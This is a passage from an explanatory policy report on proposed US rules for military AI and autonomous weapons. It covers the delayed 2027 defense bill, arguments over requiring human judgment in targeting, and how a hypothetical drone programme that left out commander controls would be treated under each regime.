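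Disputes over other subjects have held up the bill. On July 14, Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version because of the war with Iran. The vote was 50 to 46, short of the 60 needed. Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that the House passed its version on July 22 by 216 to 212. House leaders had also arranged to attach a contentious bill on voter identification. Lee does not mention the AI rules when describing the objections.

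By early December 2026 the act had not become law. On December 3 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards combining it with a farm bill and a stopgap measure to fund the government after December 11. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported that Trump and House Republicans might reject limits on military action against Iran, and that negotiators had not released the text. People outside the talks therefore could not be sure which AI rules had survived.

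The bill will lapse if it has not become law when a new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. Democrats will then control the House, which may improve the AI rules' chances, since Democrats proposed most of them. Democrats would still need the Senate's agreement, and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### Arguments over legislation

Supporters mainly want rules that do not depend on who runs the Pentagon. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to use the 2027 act to make the department uphold safety, ethics and its legal obligations as it develops military AI. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Georgia, told O'Shaughnessy and Oyer that lawmakers were responding to a fear of civilian deaths "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain".

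During the war with Iran, this fear centered on a missile attack on a school near a military base, which killed 175 people, most of them young girls. Some people speculated that Claude had played a part. The technology scholar Kevin Baker put much more of the blame on the Maven Smart System, a program for identifying targets that grew out of Project Maven, and on the officials behind it. According to Baker, Maven targeted the school because of old information about the site, which had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until 2016 at the latest.

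If Baker is right, requiring human judgment might not have prevented the attack, since an officer reviewing the target could have relied on the same outdated record. The directive also doesn't count a program that recommends targets to people as an autonomous weapon. The committee's rules on keeping target-selection records and reporting failures seem more relevant here, if Congress applies them to such programs. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcomed the Senate's efforts but argued that important gaps in civilian protection remained.

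Some supporters want a stricter standard than the committee's. In June, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, publicised a letter asking Congress to ensure that humans make the final decision on lethal force. The signatories included Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, and Mark Beall, a former director of AI policy at the Pentagon. They cited Vice President J.D. Vance, who had called for greater restrictions on AI in autonomous weapons. On a strict reading, their standard would rule out the hundred drones in the valley, while "appropriate levels of human judgment" might permit them.

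In July 2017 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he did not think it reasonable to put robots in charge of whether to take a human life. He favoured keeping the directive's limits. An officer can agree with him and still prefer that Congress leave the details to the department.

The usual argument against legislation is that it would slow American forces while China's developed whatever they liked. Speed was also Hegseth's main concern in his January strategy. The argument is weaker against the committee's bill than against an outright ban, because the department already has to conduct the senior review and test its weapons. But requiring every system to go through a testing office with a third of its former budget could cause long delays, which Congress could avoid by paying for more testers.

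Another objection is that lawmakers may fix definitions too early. S. 4656, a separate bill before Congress, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after somebody switches it on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". This definition closely follows the Defense Department's directive and excludes a drone whose operator approves each target, however little time the operator has to check. The department can change its definition by revising the directive, but Congress would have to pass another law to change one set in statute. It could do so in the annual defense authorization act, though the 2027 bill shows how easily an unrelated dispute can delay that act.

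The objection about commanders' discretion is harder to answer. Suppose drones are attacking enemy radars when the enemy jams every radio signal in the valley. The operator can no longer supervise the drones or call them off, but her commander may have good reason to let them finish, because the radars are guiding missiles at her own pilots. A strict duty of supervision would make the drones useless when the commander needed them most, but an exception for jamming would weaken the duty when an autonomous weapon is hardest to control. The directive allows a compromise in which the weapon either finishes within the time and area the commander set or stops, and the final act could do the same.

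### What would happen to a programme that ignored the rule

Suppose an Army office is developing the radar-hunting drones. To save time, it leaves out the controls that would let a commander limit how long the drones search or order them to stop.

Under the 2020 principles alone, an engineer could object that the design leaves too little room for human judgment. Her manager could reply that the commander exercises appropriate judgment when she decides to launch. His superiors could order him to add the controls, but if they agreed with him, the programme would continue, and the principles do not say who must stop it. A civilian who learned of the design could not use the principles to challenge it in court, and an auditor might report the problem after the drones were already in service.

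Directive 3000.09 would give the engineer a stronger case. The Army would have to submit the drones for senior review before formal development, and the reviewers should reject a design without the required limits on time and area. Army officials who went ahead anyway could face discipline. The office could still try to get around the directive by wrongly classing the drones as semi-autonomous, since each service makes the first judgment, or by asking for a waiver on grounds of urgent military need. It could also take its case to the Barrier Removal Board.

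A statute like the committee's would leave the same officials in charge of the review, and the Army could still misclassify the drones. But the board could no longer help, and Hegseth could excuse the missing controls only if the act let him. An official who knowingly approved the design would be breaking the law, but that alone would not make the approval a crime. Because a court might also never hear of a secret weapon, enforcement would fall mainly to the inspector general and the committees that authorise the Army's spending.

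The drones' software supplier would also have a stronger position. Under an "any lawful use" clause, a company has little ground to object when the department breaks only its own policy. If Congress required human judgment by statute, using the software without that judgment would be unlawful, and the clause would no longer cover it. The company would still have to find out how the Army was using its software and then prove that the commander's level of judgment had not been "appropriate".
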